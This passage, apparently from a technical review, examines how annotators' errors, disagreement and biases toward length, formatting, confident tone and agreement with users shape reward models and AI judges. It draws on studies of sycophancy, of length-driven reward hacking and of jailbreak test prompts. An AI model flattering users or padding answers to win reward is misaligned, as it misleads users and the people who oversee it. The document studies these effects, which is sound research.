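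The requirement that the error rate be the same for both classes matters whenever a judge can't tell which response is better. For example, a judge might know too little medicine to decide between a cautious answer and a confident one. Suppose that, among the pairs that look alike to it, the cautious answer is better 60 per cent of the time. Annotators mislabel 40 per cent of the pairs in which the cautious answer is better, but only 10 per cent of those in which the confident answer is better. Both error rates are below one half, and 72 per cent of the labels are right. But 60 per cent of the labels favour the confident answer, so the judge learns to pick it and is wrong 60 per cent of the time.

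*Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) gives a general condition that rules out such reversals. The closer the true odds are to even, the less the condition allows the two error rates to differ. A judge that knew enough medicine to separate the two groups of pairs would find that most labels in each group were correct, so whether the annotators' errors cancel out depends partly on what a language model learned before it saw any labels.

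On cases where the majority of labels is wrong, more data can't help. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) proves this with nearly matching upper and lower bounds. With enough data, ordinary training that ignores the noise has an excess error no larger than the share of cases with a wrong majority. For two classes, no method that sees only the noisy labels can guarantee less than half that share. In the second worked dataset, the bounds are 20 and 10 points. Achieving even the 10-point bound would require knowing which pairs were suspect and guessing at random on them.

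The same paper also reports encouraging evidence about human error from CIFAR-10N, a collection of small photographs that human annotators sorted into ten categories, such as cats and lorries. In its noisiest version 40 per cent of the labels are wrong, yet a simple classifier trained on them reached 95.7 per cent accuracy on the true labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that the most common label for an image is wrong at most about 4 per cent of the time. Errors are harder to overcome in preference pairs, because every mistake favours the same wrong response. With ten categories, mistakes can spread over nine wrong answers, so the right answer can be the most common with well under half of the labels.

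Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, prove that with enough comparisons, a reward model's learned scores converge to the true ones, up to an added constant. Their proof treats annotators' biases as random draws unrelated to the content of the responses. A more general part of the paper assumes that annotators are right at least half the time at every size of quality gap. Both assumptions fail when annotators consistently prefer wrong responses because they are longer, so the result covers random error but not this harmful kind of systematic error.

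Sun and colleagues also calculate how often annotators would be right in this setting when two responses come from the same model and close pairs are harder to label. The figure ranges from 67.5 to 84 per cent, depending on the annotators' skill and how much the responses vary in quality. In each case, a perfect judge's label accuracy would equal that figure.

### Limited data and memorised labels

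Real datasets are finite, and detecting a narrow majority takes many labels. The number needed grows with the inverse square of the majority's margin over one half. When 55 per cent of labels are right, finding the correct majority takes roughly 49 times as many labels as when 85 per cent are. As Sun and colleagues note, annotators usually compare a given response with only one other, so training has to average labels across similar pairs.

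A simple judge makes the effect visible. For each new pair, it looks up the most similar pairs in its training data and copies the majority of their labels. If the same sort of response is better in all of them and their errors are independent, the judge's accuracy depends on how many it consults:

| Similar pairs consulted | Accuracy where 75% of labels are right | Accuracy where 35% are right |
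|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 35% |
| 5 | 90% | 24% |
| 25 | over 99% | 6% |

More data makes this nearest-neighbour judge better where most labels are right and worse where most are wrong. Cannings and colleagues prove that nearest-neighbour methods reach the best possible accuracy when label errors are random, even if almost half the labels are wrong, provided the number of neighbours grows at a suitable rate with the dataset.

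Errors concentrated on hard cases also do limited damage if most labels remain right. Menon and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten sixes from sevens after flipping labels, mainly for digits that were hard to tell apart. With 16 per cent of labels flipped, a standard linear model still classified 98.7 per cent of new digits correctly. With 39 per cent flipped, it classified 82.6 per cent correctly. Every digit was still more likely to get the right label than the wrong one, but for hard digits the difference was too small for the model to learn reliably from the amount of data it had.

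Large neural networks can also memorise individual labels, including mistaken ones. A network that does this loses the benefit of averaging, like the judge that uses a single neighbour. Zhu and colleagues found that an image network trained end to end on noisy labels got worse as the noise increased, but a simple classifier's performance held steady when they fitted it to features that another network had learned without those labels.

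Reward models fall between the two, because their features come from a language model but developers usually adjust the whole network. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that reward models tend to memorise incorrect patterns.

Developers can try to find and remove wrong labels before training, but this works best for random errors, which matter least. Random errors stand out because they contradict the labels on similar pairs. But when annotators usually prefer a longer response that is wrong, their wrong labels match those on most similar pairs, so the correct labels look like outliers. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this difficulty for methods designed to handle uniform noise, though it deals with recorded behaviour rather than text.

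Experiments with artificial labeling errors can be misleading. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) randomly flipped different shares of the training labels to produce ten reward models of varying accuracy. This is convenient, but it can't show how a judge performs when annotators all make the same mistake.

### What a single score changes

So far we have assumed that the judge can learn each kind of pair separately. A reward model can't, because it gives each response one score and bases all its verdicts on those scores. A set of n responses has n(n − 1)/2 win probabilities, but the scores provide only n − 1 adjustable numbers (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026). For ten responses, that is 45 probabilities and nine numbers.

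*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that when no set of scores reproduces the win rates in the labels, training with enough data finds the closest win rates that scores can represent. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, an average gap between the two sets of probabilities.

The closest fit can rank responses wrongly even when most labels are right for every pair. Suppose A is the best of three responses to a maths problem, B is second and C is worst. B and C have the same layout, so C's extra mistake stands out when an annotator sees them together, and B wins 90 per cent of those comparisons. A takes a different route that is hard to check, so it beats B and C only 55 per cent of the time each. If annotators compare each pair equally often, the fitted scores rank the responses by their average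 win rate:

| Response | Win rates | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% against B, 55% against C | 55% |
| B | 45% against A, 90% against C | 67.5% |
| C | 45% against A, 10% against B | 27.5% |

The reward model ranks B first and gives A only about a 41 per cent chance of beating it, although annotators preferred A in 55 per cent of the labels. Collecting more labels in the same proportions would only make this ranking more certain.

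*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) proves that such reversals are possible and attributes them to limited attention. A vote close to 50–50 can mean that two responses are almost equally good, or that they differ greatly in a way that is hard to notice. The Bradley–Terry model treats both cases as a small difference in quality. Xing also found that human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena contain a cyclic pattern, larger than sampling noise would explain, that cannot be reproduced by giving each model a single score. A generative judge that reads both responses together is not limited to scoring each one separately, though it can still learn the majority's preference when the majority is wrong.

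A good fit to the labels also doesn't show that a judge measures quality alone. If annotators consistently favour a familiar format, and it adds the same amount to the appeal of every response that uses it, one score per response can fit the labels perfectly. Each score is then the quality that annotators notice plus any bonus for format. A response that is half a point worse on quality but gets a format bonus of 0.8 scores 0.3 higher overall, and the comparisons alone cannot separate the bonus from the quality.

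## How far annotators disagree, and whose verdict a judge learns

Two annotators can pick different responses without either making a mistake, for example when one wants a quick answer and the other wants the background. A judge trained on both people's labels still gives one verdict, so what it learns depends on whom the developer hired and how the developer combined their labels.

Few datasets show how far annotators disagree, because most publish only the combined label. MultiPref is an exception, with 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts labelled each pair. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that all 189 annotators came from the online platform Prolific, and that the dataset's creators chose the experts by education, such as whether they had a degree.

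### Crowd workers and experts on the same pairs

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared the verdicts of the two pools, crowd workers and experts. Each pool had two annotators, so it had no clear verdict when they differed, and the two experts differed on 50.1 per cent of pairs. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 pairs where the two crowd workers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The pools' labels differed on 23.6 per cent of these pairs, counting "tie" as a label. The pools picked opposite winners on 9.2 per cent, or about 265 pairs.

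The size of the disagreement depends heavily on how one treats the other pairs. If a split pool counts as a tie, the only reversals are the same 265 pairs, or 2.5 per cent of the whole dataset. If a split pool instead takes whichever of its two verdicts comes first in a fixed order, the figure rises to 29.8 per cent, although the rule itself produces many of these reversals. Jha found a similar rate in MT-Bench, where the benchmark's authors and the experts they recruited picked opposite winners on 8.5 per cent of 246 pairs.

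Chance could produce a reversal rate of 9 per cent even if experts and crowd workers had the same standards. Suppose annotators in both pools each picked the worse response at random 18 per cent of the time. Two annotators would agree on the better response in 67 per cent of comparisons and on the worse one in 3 per cent. When both pools were unanimous, they would pick opposite winners about 9 per cent of the time. Finding out how much of the real figure is due to chance would require comparing two pairs of annotators from the same pool, but MultiPref has only one pair from each.

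### Why a ranking of models can hide the disagreement

Jha also ranked the six models by how often each won, once with the experts' labels and once with the crowd's. The two rankings were identical.

This can happen because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose a model appears in 1,000 comparisons, and experts and crowd workers pick opposite winners in 92 of them. If switching from experts to crowd workers turns 50 losses into wins and 42 wins into losses, the model's win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points. In MultiPref, the actual changes ranged from a loss of 2.1 points to a gain of 2.8, and most neighbouring models in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart.

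The result is also partly due to there being only six models. When Jha repeatedly resampled the pairs, at least one model changed position in 28 per cent of the resamples. Jha estimates that with ten models spread evenly over the same range of win rates, there is an 86 per cent chance that a different pool would change at least one model's position, and that with twenty it almost certainly would.

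This cancelling helps much less when training a judge, because the loss depends on the label of each pair, so all 92 changed labels affect it. Random changes still average out over many similar pairs, but consistent ones do not. Suppose crowd workers prefer long answers to medical questions and short answers to coding questions, while experts prefer the reverse. A model that always writes long answers would gain on one topic what it lost on the other, so its rank would hardly change. But a judge can distinguish medical questions from coding questions, so on each topic it would learn opposite length preferences from the two pools. Jha did not train any reward models, so it is still unknown how much changing the pool would alter a real one.

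### Which pool judges agree with

Jha did measure how well three existing prompted judges match each pool. Two were Qwen models and one was a Google Gemma model, all small enough to run on a single workstation. Each judged 2,500 pairs twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time. The table covers only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict both times.

| Prompted judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowd | Difference |
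|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 points |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 points |

All three judges agreed more with the crowd. A developer could therefore raise a judge's reported agreement with humans by several points just by hiring different annotators.

The effect is fairly fragile, though. Over all the pairs, including those where the order of the responses changed the verdict, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and for two of the judges the range of uncertainty reaches zero. Response order and answer format mattered more. Swapping the order reversed a judge's verdict on 24 to 45 per cent of pairs. When Jha changed only one judge's required answer format, its verdicts matched its earlier ones on 47.2 per cent of 500 pairs.

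Nobody knows why the judges lean toward the crowd. Jha first suspected that noise in their verdicts was hiding an even larger lean. If so, the most consistent judges should have leaned the most, but they leaned the least. The models' developers may have used crowd workers' labels in preference training, which Jha could not check. The crowd's labels may also be more consistent than the experts', which would make them easier for any judge to match. The evidence comes from one independent researcher and three small models that had no training as judges, so we can infer little from it about a judge trained on experts' labels.

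### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset with three to five annotators per pair. They counted a pair as contested if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. In MultiPref 39 per cent of pairs are contested, and in HelpSteer2 24 per cent are. They read samples of these pairs and noted what seemed to divide the annotators. Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, and the table leaves out the rarest.

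| Cause | Example | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 356 words or 53 on whether to give a gold or silver necklace | 38% | 44% |
| Format | A numbered list or a page with headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" | 20% | 22% |
| Taste | Two bean recipes in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat | 10% | 10% |
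| Refusals that differ in wording | A lecture or an apology | 20% | 0% |
| Safety | Whether to explain how to discipline a pet physically | 16% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | Two wrong algorithms for a maths problem | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from personal preference rather than labelling mistakes. That seems right for recipes in verse, but less certain for length, the most common cause of disagreement. An annotator may choose the 356-word answer because they want the detail, or because a long answer looks like more effort went into it. The label is the same either way, so the researchers had to infer the reason from the responses.

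They also trained reward models on each dataset, first on majority labels and then on every annotator's label separately. The second method did not make the difference in score smaller for contested pairs than for pairs on which annotators agreed, even though the contested pairs' labels are split. When a contested pair from MultiPref was compared with an agreed one, the reward model trained on majority labels gave the contested pair the smaller difference about 46 per cent of the time, and the one trained on all the labels did so about 44 per cent of the time. Guessing which pair was contested would be right half the time. A likely reason is that each pair has only a few labels, so a reward model has to identify from the text alone which pairs will divide people.

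A prompted judge was no better at recognising when people disagree. It named a winner in 73.8 per cent of MultiPref's contested pairs and 73.1 per cent of the pairs on which annotators agreed. In HelpSteer2 the figures were 57.3 and 64.6 per cent. It also consistently favoured some kinds of response over others. When annotators were divided between a response that complied with a request and one that refused it, the judge chose the one that complied in 68 per cent of cases and the refusal in 18 per cent. When a request was unclear, responses that covered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, and those that asked the user what they meant scored 6.94. A model trained to ask for clarification would therefore lose points, though some users would prefer to be asked.

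Three to five annotators give only a rough idea of how much people disagree. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took requests with no single right answer, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses and 25 comparisons for each of 500 pairs of responses. They then measured how well the scores of six reward models and four prompted judges correlated with the human ratings. The correlations were substantially lower for responses on which the annotators disagreed and for responses of similar average quality.

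Part of that drop is statistical. Contested responses tend to have middling average ratings, since some people rate them high and others low, and correlations shrink when there is less variation to predict. The experiment gives good reason to distrust small differences in a judge's scores on creative requests, but it can't show whose taste the judges have learned.

### Separating slips from settled opinions

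Researchers met the same problem earlier in systems that detect toxic comments. Developers usually took the majority label for each comment as the truth, and the systems did very well by that standard. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) instead asked how many individual annotators would agree with each decision, after setting aside labels given by accident or on a passing impulse.

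Their main dataset contained about 100,000 labels from annotators who had already labelled the same comment. If an annotator departs from their usual verdict with probability p, two of their labels for one comment will differ with probability 2p(1 − p). On comments where the majority was narrow, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which makes p about 17.6 per cent. A recorded split of 60 to 40 then corresponds to a split of about 65 to 35 in annotators' usual verdicts, so annotators' inconsistency with themselves explains only a little of the disagreement.

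Scoring systems against individual annotators' settled opinions sharply lowers their apparent performance. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best published system for detecting toxic comments scored 0.95. Against settled opinions, a hypothetical system that always predicted the majority label correctly would score only 0.73. The change matters much less where people mostly agree. When the task was to decide which meaning of a word a sentence used, the majority label matched 99.7 per cent of settled opinions.

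The method separates slips from stable opinions, but a stable opinion may still be wrong. An annotator who picks the $96 answer to the question about the coat every time has a stable opinion, but it rests on an arithmetic mistake. So a developer can't infer from the proportion of stable disagreement how much of it is a legitimate difference in values, because that depends on the request. If two annotators consistently pick different answers to a question with a checkable answer, it makes sense to treat at least one of their labels as an error. But when annotators disagree about how blunt a refusal should be, a developer who discards the minority's labels as noise is siding with the majority on a question of values.

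### What a single score does with mixed preferences

When annotators do want different things, a reward model trained on all their labels has to combine their preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) analyze how it does this. They call anything that affects a label but is not part of the judge's input *hidden context*, such as who the annotator is or which instructions they followed. They prove that with unlimited labels and every pair of responses compared equally often, the model's scores always rank the responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

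A Borda count ignores how much anyone cares. Suppose 60 per cent of annotators slightly prefer response A, and 40 per cent strongly prefer response B:

| Group | Benefit from A | Benefit from B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of annotators | 1.0 | 0.9 | A |
| 40% of annotators | 0 | 1.0 | B |
| Average benefit | 0.60 | 0.94 | |

A wins 60 per cent of the labels, so the reward model scores it about 0.4 points above B. But B is much better on average, because the first group would lose very little by getting B, while the second would lose everything by getting A. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for college applicants whose users are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The assistant therefore learns to mention it less, and the students who need it may never hear of it.

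More labels wouldn't help. If the first group got 1.0 from A and nothing from B, while the second group got 0.9 from A and 1.0 from B, everyone would give the same label as before, but now A would have the higher average benefit, 0.96 against 0.40. No method that uses only these labels can identify the option with the higher average benefit in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any method that learns from comparisons alone, if people always choose what they prefer.

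As with the three responses to a maths problem earlier, ranking by average win rate can also overrule a majority when people's tastes differ. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two of them prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green. Across all the comparisons, red comes first with seven wins, ahead of blue with six and green with two, although three of the five people prefer blue to red. Without green, which nobody ranks first, blue would win. People can also gain by misreporting their preferences under this rule, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out for Borda counts in general. If the three people who like blue pretended to prefer green to red, red would drop to four wins and blue would come first.

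Real annotators are less consistent than this. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that each person chooses according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so someone who barely prefers A will often pick B. A higher β means that people more reliably choose the response that benefits them more. In the 60–40 example with β at 5, the first group picks A only 62 per cent of the time, while the second picks B almost always, so B wins 62 per cent of all labels. With β at 20, the first group picks A 88 per cent of the time, and A narrowly wins again. Inconsistent choices therefore carry information about how strongly people feel, which is lost when annotators always pick the response they prefer.

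That information is incomplete. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and β is 5, then for any method of combining the labels, there are groups of people for whom the best response has about 2.5 times the average benefit of the one the method selects. This is a worst case. Siththaranjan and colleagues also identify a favourable case, in which differences between people add the same sort of random variation to every response, and a reward model therefore ranks responses by average benefit. That condition may roughly hold for small differences in taste, but it fails when a response matters a great deal to a few people and hardly at all to the rest.

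Average benefit isn't obviously the right goal either. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whichever group has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Developers could at least record in the label how strongly each annotator prefers a response, but annotators may use "much better" and "slightly better" to describe the same strength of preference.

### Judges that predict the spread of verdicts

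Instead of a single score, a judge can output a range of scores for each response to represent how differently people would rate it. In the simplest version, the judge gives a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and the probability that an annotator prefers A to B becomes

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If people are divided about either response, the denominator grows and the prediction moves towards 50 per cent.

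Siththaranjan and colleagues trained such judges on a dataset in which half the labels recorded which response was more helpful and half recorded which was less harmful, without telling the judges which kind each label was. They then tested the judges on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful response on 25.1 per cent of these prompts. A judge that predicted a distribution of scores did so on 32.1 per cent when the team compared average scores, but on only 13.4 per cent when they compared the bottom end of each distribution. Comparing the bottom ends penalises a response that is very helpful but also dangerous, because its average is high but its bottom end is very low. This judge agreed with the helpfulness labels 66.2 per cent of the time, two percentage points less than the ordinary reward model.

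Zhang and colleagues trained a similar judge on every annotator's label, including ties and whether each preference was slight or strong. Given one pair of responses from MultiPref that annotators disagreed on and one they agreed on, it identified the contested pair about 62 per cent of the time. That was better than the ordinary reward model's 46 per cent, but the judge still missed much of the disagreement. It predicted which response annotators would choose about as well as the ordinary model, with an accuracy of 66.4 per cent compared with 66.3.

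Comparisons alone don't determine the spread, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that adding two rough labels for each response solves this. The labels record whether the response clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. For example, if the bars are at 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of people think a response clears the first and 50 per cent the second, only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both figures. The method improved results on four datasets with divided annotators. But preference datasets seldom include such labels, so the team produced them with other reward models and prompted judges, and any biases these have can pass into the new judge.

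A developer can also train several reward models instead of one. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes training a set of them to match the split among annotators, so that if 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, about 70 per cent of the models score it higher. The method doesn't need information about who the annotators were or which group they belonged to. Each model represents one coherent point of view, and a developer could use each to train a different chatbot.

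All of these judges describe what annotators will say better than a single score does, which is an advantage where people legitimately want different things. For questions with a right answer, though, they still only predict verdicts. A judge might predict perfectly that 60 per cent of annotators will choose the $96 answer and 40 per cent the $100 one, but that forecast would not show what the coat used to cost.

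## How length, style and confident tone affect annotators' verdicts

Annotators' random errors mostly cancel out in training, but shared habits, such as favouring longer or more confident responses, may not. Researchers have measured several of these habits but have found it harder to decide which are mistakes, since a response may be longer because it contains more information.

### Confident tone and unnoticed errors

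In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied what a single overall score leaves out. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by four language models. One group of crowd workers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. A second group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a factual mistake, repetition, or a refusal to answer a reasonable request.

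The team then predicted the overall scores from the marked errors. Refusals lowered scores most. Factual errors and inconsistency (misstating material the user had supplied) lowered them much less. Anyone can see a refusal, but finding a factual error usually means looking something up.

Crowd workers marked the errors in this first experiment, so the errors they missed weren't counted. For a second experiment, the team generated 1,500 new responses and added hidden style instructions to some of the requests, telling the model to answer authoritatively and persuasively, to sound cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. Crowd workers again marked the errors and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of 300 examples themselves to estimate the true error rates.

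| Style requested | Factual errors, by crowd workers | Factual errors, by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

As the tone became more assertive, the researchers found more errors and the crowd workers found fewer. The crowd found errors at more than half the researchers' rate in cautious responses, but at about an eleventh of their rate in assertive ones. Complex language made little difference to what the crowd noticed.

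The researchers' column is weaker evidence than the crowd's. Its 300 examples were spread over five styles, about 60 each, so each rate is based on between six and 15 errors, and the people counting them knew what the experiment was about. Cautious responses also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. The fall in the crowd's column, from 7.1 to 2.2 per cent, is based on many more responses.

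Ratings of assertiveness also correlated with ratings of quality (0.68), and the cautious responses scored worst. An annotator who misses an error won't mark the response down for it, and may prefer the response if its tone is confident. When a confident wrong answer is paired with a hesitant correct one, annotators' verdicts are therefore likely to conflict with response quality, although Hosking and colleagues did not measure how often annotators choose the wrong answer in such pairs.

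Asking annotators about each kind of error separately does not fully solve this. As an attention check, the team sometimes showed responses that a model had written for a different request. Crowd workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as factually wrong more often, even though the team had told them to judge facts regardless of the request. They seem to have formed a general impression first and let it influence their other answers.

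### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how often the longer response in a pair is also the preferred one. The longer response was preferred 55.7 per cent of the time in WebGPT, a collection of human comparisons between answers to open-ended questions, and 59.6 per cent of the time among technical answers ranked by upvotes on Stack Exchange. The figure was 63.1 per cent in a third dataset, but there a language model had been instructed to write the "good" and "bad" responses, so the figure reflects that procedure rather than anyone's preference.

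These leanings are mild, but the reward models the team trained on WebGPT developed a strong one. Among eight responses to the same request, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.72. This seems to be because the other labels were hard to learn. On most training pairs, the reward model barely preferred one response over the other. Its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length.

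The team then trained language models without a learned judge, using a reward that depended only on how close a response's length was to a target. The table shows how often each trained model's responses beat those of the model it started from.

| Dataset | Trained with a reward model | Trained on length alone | Longest of eight from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
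| Stack Exchange | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Synthetic dialogues | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Length alone reproduced nearly all of the gain. But these verdicts came from OpenAI models standing in for human annotators, and such models may themselves be biased towards length. The last column also shows that, on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight responses gave longer text than training on length did (141 tokens, or word pieces, compared with 118) but won less often. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged padding, so the trained model reached its target length by writing more descriptive answers.

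People's preference for longer responses also has limits. Hosking and colleagues found that ratings rose with length until repetition set in. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where users compare the responses of two anonymous models. A length difference of one standard deviation raised the longer answer's odds of winning by 45 per cent when answers were short, but by only 6 per cent when they were already long. This is consistent with voters mainly valuing the information that very short answers lack.

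Specialists seem open to the same influence. In *CQA-Eval* (Bologna, Pan and colleagues, 2025), six physicians rated answers to 100 real patients' questions. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Meta's Llama 3.1. The raters judged either a whole answer or up to six of its sentences, one at a time.

| Answer written by | Average length in tokens | Correctness, judged whole | Correctness, by sentence |
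|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 106 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4 | 124 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Llama 3.1 | 170 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Raters scored the physicians' answers as clearly the least correct when judging whole answers, but put them at the top when judging individual sentences, and they also agreed with each other more when judging by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suggest that raters mistook length and elaboration for correctness when they saw the whole answer. They did not test this, and the answer lengths fit the explanation only loosely. GPT-4's answers were just 18 tokens longer than the physicians' and scored 0.14 higher, while Llama's were 46 tokens longer than GPT-4's and scored only 0.01 higher.

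Another possibility is that the raters marked answers down for omissions. Every sentence in an answer can be correct even if the answer leaves out something the patient needs, and raters who judge one sentence at a time won't count the omission. The physicians' answers also scored lowest for relevance under both methods, so the raters may have found them lacking in detail. If so, the score of 0.78 reflects a real fault in the answers but is a poor measure of their correctness.

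*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of length. The team had a language model write documents at three intended levels of quality for 30 legal tasks, and 51 practising lawyers compared them. The lawyers preferred the document of higher intended quality 66.9 per cent of the time, but it was usually also longer. The team therefore regenerated the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. The team estimates that about 66 per cent of the better documents' original advantage over chance was associated with length.

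If the better document wins 67 per cent of comparisons when it is longer, it has a 17-point advantage over an even split. By this estimate, 66 per cent of that advantage, or about 11 points, is associated with length, and the other six points with everything else. When the better document is shorter, length counts against it, and it wins only about 45 per cent. The calculation assumes that being longer helps a document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. Yang and colleagues caution against reading the whole 66 per cent as bias, because a longer version of a weak document may cover more of the law, which is a real improvement.

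### Formatting and warmth

Chatbot Arena, the website whose votes Frick and colleagues used to test judges, began adjusting its rankings for style in August 2024. Its normal ranking is a Bradley–Terry model with one strength r for each language model, not for each response. As Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang explain in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, the adjusted version adds terms for the difference in style between the two responses:

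P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …)

Each z measures one difference between the two responses, in length or in the number of headings, lists or bold phrases, and each γ is the weight on that difference that best fits the votes. For length, z is based on the difference in tokens divided by the total tokens in both responses. A 20-token difference gives 0.33 when the responses have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The strengths r describe how often a model would win if both responses had the same length and formatting.

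The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini below most of the leading models of the time and raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B. Length mattered far more than any other feature. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, put its weight at 0.238, compared with 0.029 for headings, 0.020 for lists and 0.014 for bold type. They also used a language model to classify the tone of each response. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64 per cent of the time, a figure not adjusted for length or for which model wrote them.

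In the French votes, by contrast, bold type and varied vocabulary mattered more than length. The estimate for each feature depends heavily on which others are included in the calculation, because long answers tend to have more of all of them. Taken alone, a typical difference in bold type raised a response's odds of winning by 27 per cent. This fell to 19 per cent when the calculation included the other formatting features, and to 11 per cent when it also included length and vocabulary, compared with 17 per cent for varied vocabulary and 8 per cent for length. An 11 per cent increase in the odds raises an even chance of winning to 52.6 per cent.

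Bold type also had less effect in longer conversations. It raised the odds by 16 per cent when people voted after a single exchange, but by only 3 per cent after several. People may stop relying on layout once they have read more, but users chose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its origin in 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's views. Using only those features, a simple statistical model correctly predicted which response annotators preferred in 71.3 per cent of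 new pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

No single feature dominated annotators' verdicts, and the strongest changed a response's chance of being preferred by about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Annotators also favoured truthful responses.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* tested what happens when truth and agreement conflict, using 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. Crowd workers compared a response that agreed with the user and one that corrected the mistake with an explanation. They mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. The reward model used to train Anthropic's Claude 2, itself trained partly on human verdicts, scored agreement above the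 explained correction for 45 per cent of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the model scored agreement higher for 95 per cent of all the misconceptions.

These crowd workers did not hold the mistaken beliefs themselves and could not look anything up, so the experiment measured whether a persuasive falsehood could fool a third party, not whether people reward agreement with their own views. The falsehoods were also unusually persuasive because the team had picked each from 4,096 attempts using a reward model. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites experiments in which users judged responses addressed to them and rated sycophantic ones as higher in quality.

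However, agreeing with the user is often the right response. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated cases where the user's claim was valid from cases where it was not. A language model graded how far each response sided with the user, and the team compared the chosen responses with the rejected ones in three datasets. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the chosen response was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

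| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or personal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or personal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

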